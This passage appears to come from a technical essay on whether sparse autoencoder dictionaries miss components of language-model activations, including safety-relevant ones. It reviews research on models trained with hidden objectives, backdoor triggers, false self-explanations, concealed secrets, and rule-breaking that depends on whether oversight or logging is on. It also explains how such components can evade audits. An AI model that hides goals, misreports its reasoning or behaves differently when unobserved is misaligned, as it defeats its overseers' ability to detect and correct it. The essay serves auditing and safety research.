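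These conditions are necessary for an optimum but don't guarantee one. The cosine condition also treats the missing component as one of the residual's principal directions, so its strength is uncorrelated with the rest of the residual. Real SAEs also make errors because their encoders are weak. The theory is most useful as a warning that even a perfectly trained dictionary can omit components.

### Components that occur only inside other components

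The example assumed that the missing component sometimes appears while each latent is off. This assumption fails in Dorrell's example, where the missing component is "labrador" and the dictionary has a latent for "dog". Every labrador is a dog, so the labrador component is always absent when the dog latent is off. With the same numbers as before, $s$ is then always −0.01 on those tokens, the two limits coincide, and the cosine has to be exactly 0.101. A dog latent perpendicular to the labrador direction doesn't satisfy this, so an optimal dictionary must mix some of that direction into the dog latent, however different the labrador and dog directions are.

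This happens because the best direction for the dog latent is roughly the average of what it must reconstruct when it is on, and some of those dogs are labradors. A component that is independent of dogs appears equally often whether the dog latent is on or off. The offset accounts for that component's average, so the component does not shift the dog direction towards it.

The mixing can be slight, though. Suppose that 10% of tokens mention dogs and 1% mention labradors, both components have size 1 and perpendicular directions, and the penalty is negligible. The best single latent has a cosine of only 0.11 with the labrador direction, and the residual on a labrador token still has 78% of the labrador component's squared length. An auditor would see a latent that looks like "dog" and would have to find most of the labrador component elsewhere. The same would be true of a general latent for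 code and a backdoor component active only in code.

With another latent, the SAE divides the category into labradors and other dogs rather than learning one latent for "dog" and another for "labrador". A latent labelled "dog" may then fail to activate on labradors, a labelling failure called absorption. The split occurs because, in an optimal dictionary, no latent activates only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. Dorrell tested this prediction on about 3,700 latents of the GPT-2 SAE, or 14 million ordered pairs, and found no violations on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on.

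### Weak components beside strong ones

The amount by which a latent reduces reconstruction error grows with the square of the component's size, so SAE training favours large components. But a component's size may not match how much the later layers use it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports a case in GPT-2 small where the SAE mostly missed a component that the model uses.

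The researchers studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One attention head, a unit in the model's attention sublayers, represents both names in the vector that determines which words it draws information from. Removing either name changed the model's preference for the right answer by a similar amount. The researchers could find directions for both names because they knew which names each sentence contained. For each name, they averaged the activations over the sentences that contained it in a given role and subtracted the overall average.

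SAEs trained on the same sentences did worse, learning latents for many of the names in Mary's role but for few in John's across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties. The components for Mary's role were slightly longer. As Makelov and colleagues subtracted more of these components from the activations, the SAEs learned steadily more latents for John's role. They call the effect feature occlusion and reproduced it in a toy model with random directions of similar lengths.

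The formula $p\,(a-\mu)^2$ doesn't fully explain this. Every sentence has one name in each role, and the lengths differ only a little, so a large enough dictionary should include both sets. The formula treats each component in isolation, but these components are always active together, which seems to matter. The evidence comes from one task in one small model, with SAEs that the researchers didn't tune exhaustively. It is still evidence against assuming that whatever the SAE missed was unimportant, because the model used both names about equally.

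### Text the dictionary never saw

The $p$ in the formula is the component's frequency in the SAE's training text, which may differ greatly from its frequency in the text an auditor cares about. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages, reconstructed activations on the name sentences notably less well than SAEs trained on those sentences.

The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by swapping active latents. With the specialised SAEs, swapping up to six latents changed the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name in Mary's role. The general SAEs often needed 32 or more swaps for any clear effect. As a control, the researchers trained specialised SAEs on the task's sentences with directions frozen at random values. These controlled the answer about as well as the general SAEs, whose directions were learned from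 web pages. Yet the general SAEs had many latents that matched names and positions, so a dictionary can have recognisable latents for a task without capturing how the model performs it.

The GPT-2 SAEs were also trained on OpenWebText, and Dorrell used the cosine condition to test them on other kinds of text. For each text, he computed the smallest penalty at which the condition would hold and divided it by the penalty used in training. A ratio above 1 means the dictionary can't be optimal for that text, because the residual contains something that one of the latents should have captured.

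| Text | Ratio |
|---|---|
| OpenWebText, other web text, and English, German and French Wikipedia | 0.19 to 0.35 |
| The Pile, a mixed collection | 0.45 to 0.81 |
| Computer code | 1.0 to 1.9 |

On code, the dictionary with 24,576 latents narrowly failed, with four latents over the limit by 1% to 5%. A dictionary with 768 latents failed clearly. The latents over the limit all aligned with the largest direction in the residual, which runs from indentation spaces to fragments of variable names. Most of these latents respond to formatting or odd characters in web text, but in code they fire mainly on whitespace. Dorrell concludes that code has structure that the dictionary could usefully have captured.

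The largest directions in the residual were bigger on German and French text than on English web text, with standard deviations of 4 to 9 against about 3. The dictionary still passed the test, because none of these directions lined up with a latent in a way that broke the condition. Passing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. The test detects a missing component only when that component conflicts with an existing latent, so it misses components that are nearly perpendicular to every latent, which an optimal dictionary is free to omit.

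The latents' meanings shifted too. One that responds to foreign phrases in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique", fires widely on French Wikipedia, where a label based on English examples would be of little use to an auditor. An auditor of a chat assistant should expect similar trouble from a dictionary trained on few conversations.

### Latents that lose their place

A top-k rule can leave a component in the residual even when the dictionary has a latent for it. Suppose three perpendicular components are active with strengths 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and the SAE can use only two latents. Even with a perfect dictionary, the third component stays in the residual, and it accounts for 0.64/2.45, or 26%, of the activation's squared length.

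Raising $k$ to 3 fixes this example, but in SAEs trained on GPT-2, a larger $k$ made rare latents less dependable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, and measured how often a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. For latents active on roughly 0.5% to 5% of inputs, this rate fell from 64.5% at $k = 32$ to 49.7% at $k = 128$. Dictionary size made a difference of only about two percentage points. Meanwhile, reconstruction improved, with the mean squared error of the largest dictionary falling from 1.35 to 0.89.

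They attribute this to the scores near the cutoff being so close together that a small change in wording can reorder them. In one example, a latent fell from rank 128, just inside the cutoff, to rank 155 on a paraphrase with the same content. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

Part of the decline may occur because only latents that fire can fail the paraphrase test. A larger $k$ admits weakly active latents that a smaller $k$ excludes, and these are the most likely to drop out. The result therefore shows only that the additional latents at a large $k$ are unreliable, not that a small $k$ reveals more components.

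Huang and colleagues also added a training term to keep a latent ranked above its competitors when the wording changes. On held-out texts, the latents' survival rate under rewording rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, while the reconstruction error barely changed. Two dictionaries can therefore have nearly the same residual but differ noticeably in how reliably their latents fire. The added term helped much less on a small Qwen model and not at all on Gemma 2 9B.

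The paraphrase tests don't establish whether a concept is lost when a latent stops firing. Some latents track wording, which a paraphrase is supposed to change, and other latents may represent the same meaning after the paraphrase. The tests also used activations averaged over a whole text, while SAEs normally read one token at a time. And a latent active on 0.5% of inputs fires far more often than a backdoor trigger would appear, so the study doesn't measure how reliably a latent for a trigger would fire.

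### Components with more than one direction

So far each component has had a single direction and a varying strength, but some components may need several directions. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 11 p.m. is close to midnight. The circle lies in a plane, so it takes two directions to describe.

An SAE can cover the circle with latents pointing at different hours. If it has eight evenly spaced latents and can use only one at a time, the residual contains 5% of the representation's squared length on average, and 15% for a time midway between two latents. Sixteen latents reduce the average to 1.3%, and 32 reduce it to 0.3%. If the SAE can use two latents at a time, it can reconstruct every point exactly as a weighted sum of the two neighbouring latents. Each added dimension of a representation multiplies the number of latents needed for a given accuracy.

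Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries explains why this division has no natural end. With unlimited latents and a very small penalty, an optimal dictionary has one latent for each distinct direction from the offset to the training activations. Activations along a straight line need at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that SAEs for Gemma 2 learn such pairs for components active on a large share of tokens. But a circle has as many directions as there are different times in the training text, so a wider dictionary keeps cutting it into smaller arcs.

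The residual from a circle points to one side of the nearest latent or the other, depending on the time, so it doesn't correspond to any one missing component. An additional latent helps only with its own arc. An auditor who investigated the 5% left by eight latents would find only the error from approximating a component that the dictionary already represents with those latents.

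## Have dictionaries missed things that matter for safety?

At least one well-studied dictionary lost part of a safety-relevant concept, whether a user is asking for something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported this in March 2025 after training some probes on a model's activations and others on a dictionary's version of them. Other researchers have trained hidden behaviours into models and measured how often auditors find them, which is closer to searching for unknown dangers than probing is.

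### Harmful intent

Smith and colleagues studied the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. They took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They added jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. They also put some harmful texts inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting alarming vocabulary. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples. A harder test set contained 3,850 prompts drawn from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were absent from training.

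The score was the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On the harder test set, a linear probe on the raw activations scored about 0.999. The same kind of probe scored 0.048 lower on the reconstructions, so it ranked about 5% of the pairs wrongly, compared with roughly 0.1% on the raw activations. On fresh prompts similar to the training examples, the loss was only 0.0018, so an auditor who tested the dictionary only on such prompts would hardly have noticed a problem.

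Probes that used a few latents also did worse. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the harder set. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

Dictionaries often miss concepts that are rare in their training text, and these dictionaries had not been trained on any conversations generated by the chat model. Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data. The extra training closed about half the gap between the sparse probes and the raw-activation probe, but it reduced the loss on the reconstructions only from 0.048 to 0.039. Unfamiliar text therefore seems to explain only a small part of that loss, although the team warned that its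 set-up might be too noisy to reveal differences between training methods.

### What a gap between two probes establishes

A linear probe scores an activation by its product with a direction $w$, and the score splits exactly between the reconstruction and the residual:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e .$$

If the residual were zero, a probe trained on reconstructions would be identical to one trained on activations. A gap between their performance that is larger than sampling noise therefore proves that the dictionary failed to reconstruct something that affects how well a probe detects the concept. The reconstructions may not have lost the concept entirely, though. Smith and colleagues' probe on the reconstructions did almost perfectly on familiar prompts, so the reconstructions might contain a better direction that the training examples weren't enough to identify.

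The toy dictionary from earlier loses information more completely. It has latents along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ but none for the model's third direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. With one active latent per token, it reconstructs both component 3 at strength 1 and component 2 at strength 0.8 as $(0, 0.8)$. No probe can distinguish the two cases from the reconstruction, but a probe on the activation can, because the activation's first coordinate is 0.6 in the first case and 0 in the second.

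With two active latents per token, the reconstruction is perfect and the gap disappears, but the dictionary still has no latent for component 3. Seeing this requires probing the latents separately, because each one fires on both component 3 and another component. Comparing activations with reconstructions can therefore reveal what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If a concept is reconstructed but has no latent of its own, comparing reconstructions with single latents can reveal it.

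A successful probe on the residual is hard to interpret because an L1 penalty leaves part of every active component there. The probe could detect harmful intent even if the dictionary had a good latent for it. Its success would show that the residual contains information about harmful intent, but not that the reconstruction lacks it.

If a probe comparison shows no gap, the result applies only to the concept tested, and only on prompts like those in the test. A dictionary could pass the test for harmful intent and still miss a component the model uses to recognise that it is being tested. So although a probe comparison can show that a dictionary is incomplete, passing any number of them doesn't prove that it is complete.

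Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the latents may be messy versions of the right concepts, or the dictionary may lack necessary directions. The latents may also represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. The probe on the reconstructions could use all the active latents, so its worse performance suggests that directions are missing, but it can't show how much each of the other causes contributed.

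Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that sparse probes don't test completeness. He expects that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. This is a good reason not to treat the sparse-probe results as evidence that the SAE missed something. The objection doesn't affect the reconstruction result, because an SAE with nothing missing would have no gap there.

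### Probes for many concepts

Harmful intent might have been an unlucky choice of concept, so it helps to test many. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran their main tests on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B. For each set, they trained a probe on up to 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two answers, and compared it with five kinds of classifier trained on raw activations.

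They tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the ordinary methods. For each question, they chose the best method on validation examples and scored it on separate test examples. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and including SAE probes among the options slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes gave no average benefit when there were very few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when many labels were wrong. The probes also often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance by being in another language.

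This is broad evidence about whether dictionaries are useful, but weaker evidence about whether they omit anything. A probe restricted to 128 latents can fail even when the dictionary has kept the information, because the information is spread over other latents. Kantamneni and colleagues found that dictionary size had little effect on the probes' performance, while allowing more active latents per token improved it. This suggests that the limit on active latents hurts the probes more than a shortage of dictionary entries does. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team's summary, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

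The results for other safety topics are mixed. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, in which ordinary linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes. They also cite a study of biology-related misuse in which SAE probes did slightly better, because the researchers could take each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes that learn how to weight tokens did as well as SAE probes that pool latents this way.

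A concept can also lose its latents when only the training settings change. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, trained SAEs on one layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and counted latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. To count, a latent had to fire on enough queries about a topic and fire much less on rewritten versions without it. The SAEs for the MLP output had the same number of latents but allowed different numbers to be active per token:

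| Active latents per token | Mean squared error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The language model was the same in every row, so the absence of a latent doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The SAE with by far the smallest residual had no safety latents, so an auditor who chose a dictionary by its residual would have chosen the worst one for finding these topics. That SAE used 2,000 latents to describe activations of 2,048 numbers, and about a tenth of its latents fired on every token, so few of them could distinguish one topic from another.

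### Detection and discovery

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these failures count only against using SAEs for concepts that researchers have already chosen, as when they probe for harmful intent or steer a model towards a particular topic. They think SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, such as those that predict that readers will click on a headline, because SAEs turn an enormous space of possible answers into a list that people can search.

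They accept that SAEs are at a disadvantage in detection, since a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the activation. One of their examples of discovery is a study in which SAE latents showed that a language model writing a couplet represented "rabbit", a candidate rhyme, before it started the second line. Few people would have thought to build a probe for that. Smith and colleagues also learned from a latent for question marks that only the harmless prompts in their own data contained questions. Without a correction, their probes could have learned to detect punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found problems of this kind without SAEs, by reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

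Peng and colleagues convincingly defend SAEs as a source of hypotheses. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data directly and check whether the concept predicts the outcome. This test doesn't use the latent, so it hardly matters that the latent missed some of the examples.

Discoveries made with a dictionary can't show that nothing is hidden. If a latent leads an auditor to a concealed goal, that finding is valid however many other goals the dictionary missed. But if the auditor finds nothing, the conclusion that nothing is hidden depends entirely on how much the dictionary misses. SAEs can therefore be useful for discovery even if they do poorly on detection tests. Those tests matter even more for a claim that nothing is hidden, because researchers can count omissions only among concepts they already know are present.

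Marks agrees that people who hoped SAEs would lead to enumerative safety should probably change their views a lot. He doesn't share that hope. He doubts that exhaustive, exact interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate kind, and he treats SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering.

### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well a tool finds things an auditor hasn't been told to look for by training a hidden behaviour into a model and giving the auditor the model without describing the behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) introduced this kind of auditing game. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) reports that tools that read activations, including SAEs, have clearly helped auditors in such games.

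However, an auditor who was helped by a dictionary may not have needed it. Marks later said that semantic search, which looks for texts by their meaning, was a good baseline in his team's game. He concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised. Researchers have to compare an audit with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, before they can credit the dictionary with the discovery.

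*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and doesn't disclose it when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with tools the researchers provide. The most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model being investigated.

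Activation oracles compete more directly with dictionaries. They are language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested them on models trained to keep secrets. Twenty of the models played Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier method.

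On both tasks, the best earlier interpretability methods used the logit lens, not SAEs. The logit lens translates an activation directly into the words it makes most likely. SAE methods were the best earlier interpretability methods on a third task, in which the model concealed what it had learned about the user's gender, but the oracle beat them there too. Black-box methods did well on all three tasks. The best one had the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is", written as if the user were speaking. The oracle matched or beat this method on only two of them.

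An oracle reads the whole activation, so it might use information that a dictionary would leave in the residual. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the methods also differed in how they chose tokens and how they turned their readings into an answer. An oracle also can't replace a complete list, because its answers are often wrong with no sign of uncertainty, and it produces no residual that an auditor could use to measure what those answers left out.

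### When a model won't explain itself

If a model reveals its planted behaviour when asked in the right way, it is hard to tell what an interpretability tool contributed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model to follow hidden rules. Each rule used some of ten labelled facts to give a yes-or-no answer. In one scenario, the facts included the level of oversight and whether logging was on, and the model decided whether to violate a safety policy. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation based on irrelevant facts, and a third received no training in explanation.

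Zhong and colleagues also derived a limit on what any tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's answer to a new input $X$, $D$ the answers already observed, $V$ any explanation the model has given and $W$ the tool's output. The best achievable accuracy can rise by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} ,$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond everything else the auditor has. If the explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero and no dictionary can help, however complete it is.

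In the experiment, a language model saw ten questions with the suspect model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and inferred a rule. Another language model then used that rule to predict further answers. The SAE tool supplied descriptions of the latents that seemed most relevant to each answer. Relevance patching instead estimated how much each of the ten facts affected the answer. The percentages of correct predictions were:

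| Extra information | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

The SAE descriptions gave the auditor no measurable help, even when the model's own explanation was false and the auditor most needed another source. Relevance patching did help, so the model's internals contained useful information that the SAE tool did not provide. Scores based on SAE latents did no better than chance when Zhong and colleagues tried to distinguish the facts a rule used from those it ignored.

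The dictionary may still have had latents for oversight or logging. The auditor could see all ten facts in the prompt and needed to know which ones determined the answer. Even a complete list of active latents describes what the model represents and may not show how the model uses it. The dictionaries also came from Gemma Scope and were trained before the rules were planted, so a dictionary trained on the altered models might do better. The rules were artificial and the models small, but as Zhong and colleagues argue, failure in such a simple setting is a bad sign for harder ones.

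### From discoveries to a recall estimate

Planted behaviours allow a researcher to estimate recall, the share of hidden components that a dictionary reveals. Suppose researchers plant 20 components and an auditor using only the dictionary finds all of them. If the true recall is $r$ and each discovery is independent of the others, the chance of this result is $r^{20}$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $r$ at which the chance falls to 5%:

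$$r^{20} = 0.05, \qquad r = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86 .$$

A dictionary that finds all 20 components could therefore still miss one in seven overall. If it finds 19 of the 20, the lower bound on recall drops to about 78%. To support a recall of at least 95%, the auditor would need 59 discoveries without a miss, and to support 99%, the auditor would need 299.

An audit for completeness has to find every hidden component, and at 86% recall the chance of doing so falls as the number of components grows. With ten components, the chance is $0.86^{10}$, or about 22%, assuming each is found independently.

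The components have to be independent tests, but in practice many are variations on a few ideas. If an auditor solved all 56 AuditBench models, the formula would give a bound of about 95%. But those models share 14 behaviours. If success on one version of a behaviour nearly guarantees success on the others, the effective number of tests is closer to 14 and the bound is about 81%.

Researchers also have to count only the discoveries that the auditor made using the dictionary. If the auditor found the behaviour by writing prompts, the result measures the recall of the whole audit. The score needs a limit on wrong guesses too, because an auditor who reported every suspicious latent could reach high recall while raising many false alarms.

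### Do natural components resemble planted ones?

The calculation assumes that the planted components are a random sample of the components an auditor wants to find. No one can draw such a sample, because the naturally occurring components are unknown. Researchers can instead test whether the results stay the same when behaviours are planted in different ways. Sheshadri and colleagues found that audit success varied greatly with the training method. Models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made audits harder still. A recall estimate from such a benchmark therefore depends on the benchmark's mixture of training methods, and nobody knows which mixture would represent natural behaviours.

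Karvonen, Ong and colleagues made a more direct comparison by studying behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI investigator searched a model's responses to tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, for anything unexpected, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30.

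The researchers then asked another AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Sometimes it could use SAEs, activation oracles or a related tool that describes activations in words. The SAE tool listed the 15 most active latents, with their descriptions, at up to 32 tokens per request. None of the tools improved the predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or the smaller Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when AI systems from two other companies made the predictions, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't change it.

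Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to audit because narrow training leaves conspicuous traces. In the Taboo models, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation, and the secret word may be among them. But when a parameter name causes an error, the cause is already in the prompt, so the relevant latents look like an ordinary description of the text. The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them.

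This is the best evidence here against assuming that natural components resemble planted ones, but the auditing games required identifying the hidden behaviour itself, whereas these predictions were about the effect of a specific edit. A natural hidden goal might also be easier to notice than a coding error, since it could be active when nothing in the prompt calls for it. But a goal that stays inactive until a rare trigger appears would not be noticeable in this way in ordinary conversations.

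An auditor can calculate how much the bound on recall depends on the assumption that natural hidden components are as easy to find as planted ones. If this is true of a fraction $q$ of the natural components, and nothing is known about the rest, finding all 20 planted components gives a lower bound of only $0.86\,q$, which is 43% if $q$ is one half.

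## Would a perfect reconstruction rule out a hidden component?

A dictionary could reconstruct a model's activations perfectly and still lack a latent for a component the model uses. Latents with harmless labels could together reconstruct that component's part of the activations. Under certain mathematical conditions, an exact sparse reconstruction does recover every component, but language models probably violate several of those conditions. Trained dictionaries often miss components even in simplified simulations.

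### An exact dictionary that explains nothing

Suppose the activation has $m$ numbers and the dictionary has $2m$ latents, one in each direction along each coordinate axis. With $m = 2$, the activation $(0.3, -1.2)$ is 0.3 times the first axis plus 1.2 times the negative of the second, and an encoder with a ReLU finds these strengths exactly. The residual is zero on every input, including untested ones, and the spliced model is identical to the original. But the latents are just the neurons with their positive and negative values separated, so they are no easier to interpret than the neurons.

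This dictionary isn't sparse, since about half its latents fire on each token. A limit on active latents would exclude it, but would still allow a dictionary with one latent for every activation in the sample. That dictionary would reconstruct the sample exactly with one latent per token, but the only accurate label for each latent would be "this word in this document". An exact reconstruction is therefore informative only if the dictionary is both sparse and much smaller than the data.

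### Harmless labels for a harmful component

Even a small, fairly sparse dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without having a latent for every component. In the earlier toy model, the components lie along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the dictionary has latents for only the first two. Suppose component 1 represents French text, component 2 represents cooking, and component 3 represents a backdoor's trigger phrase, which appears on one token in 10,000. The other tokens are split evenly between French and cooking, each at strength 1. On the trigger, the French latent activates at 0.6 and the cooking latent at 0.8, leaving no residual.

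Someone who labels the first latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly will never see the trigger, because French text always activates it more. About one in 5,000 of the tokens that activate it is a trigger, so a random sample of 100 has only a 2% chance of including one. The label "French" is correct for the other 99.98%.

The two latents firing together would be a clue if French and cooking never otherwise appeared together. But if the data also contains French recipes, the auditor would have to notice that the latents are firing at unusual strengths and know what those strengths mean.

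### When sparse data have only one dictionary

Mathematicians call a dictionary identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The simpler question is whether a known dictionary can describe one activation in two ways. David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a classical answer in 2003. Let every direction have length 1, and let the coherence $M$ be the largest overlap between two of them:

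$$M = \max_{i \ne j} |d_i \cdot d_j| .$$

If an activation is an exact sum of $k$ latents and

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{M}\right),$$

then no other combination of $k$ or fewer latents gives the same activation.

To see why, suppose two such combinations existed. Their difference would be a weighted sum of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. Let $c$ be the size of its largest coefficient. Along that latent's direction, the other terms can cancel at most $(2k-1)Mc$, and they would have to cancel all of $c$. That requires $(2k-1)M \ge 1$, which the condition rules out. The same argument works under the weaker condition that any $2k$ directions are linearly independent. The smallest number of linearly dependent directions is the dictionary's spark, so this condition is $\text{spark} > 2k$.

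In the toy model, $M = 0.8$ and the bound is 1.125. The guarantee therefore covers only $k = 1$, so a dictionary with all three directions has only one single-latent description of each activation. The theorem does not rule out the two-latent dictionary because that dictionary uses two latents on the trigger, where the three-direction dictionary needs only one.

In any dictionary of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least about 0.015, so the coherence condition can cover at most 33 active latents. For random directions the largest overlap is about 0.1, and the condition covers only five. Many dictionaries in use keep 50 or 100 latents active. The spark condition allows far more, and random directions would satisfy it up to $k = 2{,}048$. But nobody can check it for a large dictionary, because there are far too many combinations to test. It also doesn't address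 cases where two descriptions match an activation almost equally well.

These results take the dictionary as given, whereas an auditor has to learn it. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer proved in 2015 that sparse data can determine the dictionary too. If the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the samples are varied enough, any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the samples exactly, using $k$ latents for each, must have the same directions. In that setting, a zero residual would mean that every component has its own latent. The variety requirement is demanding, though. Five active components out of 65,536 allow about $10^{22}$ combinations, and no training text contains more than a tiny fraction of them.

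### What newer theorems assume

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE's training objective generally doesn't lead to the true components unless they are extremely rare. In one of their examples, three components lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The three directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged. The strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore reconstruct it perfectly but omit the third component, which was present. The SAE solution that Cui and colleagues derive finds only the first component, with strength 0.3.

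In this example the activation has lost the information, so later layers can't recover it from this layer either. That should worry an auditor less than a component the model can still use, unless another layer still contains the lost information.

Cui and colleagues prove that the best SAE recovers every component in the limit where components are so rare that a token hardly ever has more than one. They assume that components occur independently and that overlapping directions point away from each other. The best SAE is unique only if the number of latents equals the number of components.

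Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, examine when a trained network represents the underlying variables linearly in the first place. If a network trained to classify its inputs has at least as many dimensions as the classification requires, the part of its representation that affects the output is a linear function of those variables. If the variables are also sparse and meet the spark condition, that part determines them uniquely. With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear, and the guarantee fails.

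Their simulations also show that unsupervised dictionary learning can fail to fully recover the variables even when recovery is possible. The spark condition held throughout, and a supervised method recovered the variables almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and did notably worse as more became active.

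A language model probably violates several of these assumptions. An SAE may need hundreds of latents per token. Concepts depend on one another, since every labrador is a dog, and related concepts probably have directions that point partly the same way. Nobody knows how many components there are, and some, such as the time of day, may need several directions. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap is that natural data may not come from a true set of sparse variables at all.

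### Smaller residuals with worse latents

Allowing more active latents makes the residual smaller but can make the directions worse, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn in the title of their 2025 paper, *Sparse but Wrong*. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, provides a small example. Bal, an independent researcher, trained a toy model that compresses 32 components into eight dimensions. It drops ten of them and represents the other 22. He then trained top-k SAEs with 128 latents on its activations and counted a component as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring sign. The averages over three runs were:

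| Active latents allowed | Mean squared residual | Components recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The residual shrank by a factor of more than 30, while recovery fell sharply. Each input has fewer than two active components on average, so the larger limits allow many alternative descriptions. The size of the drop in recovery is uncertain, because when Bal retrained the last SAE with a different numerical set-up, it recovered 18 of the 22.

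Recovery can also fail when the sparsity setting is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 components, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active. When all components were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the components. One of the three, BatchTopK, limits active latents across a whole batch of tokens rather than for each token, and it recovered three of the 3,200.

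The top-k result is encouraging for SAEs, and it shows that recovery can succeed well beyond what the coherence condition guarantees. Random directions this crowded have a coherence of about 0.5, which guarantees uniqueness only for a single active latent. But the success depended on all components being equally common. When Korznikov and colleagues made some components much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the components and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

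### Different runs, different latents

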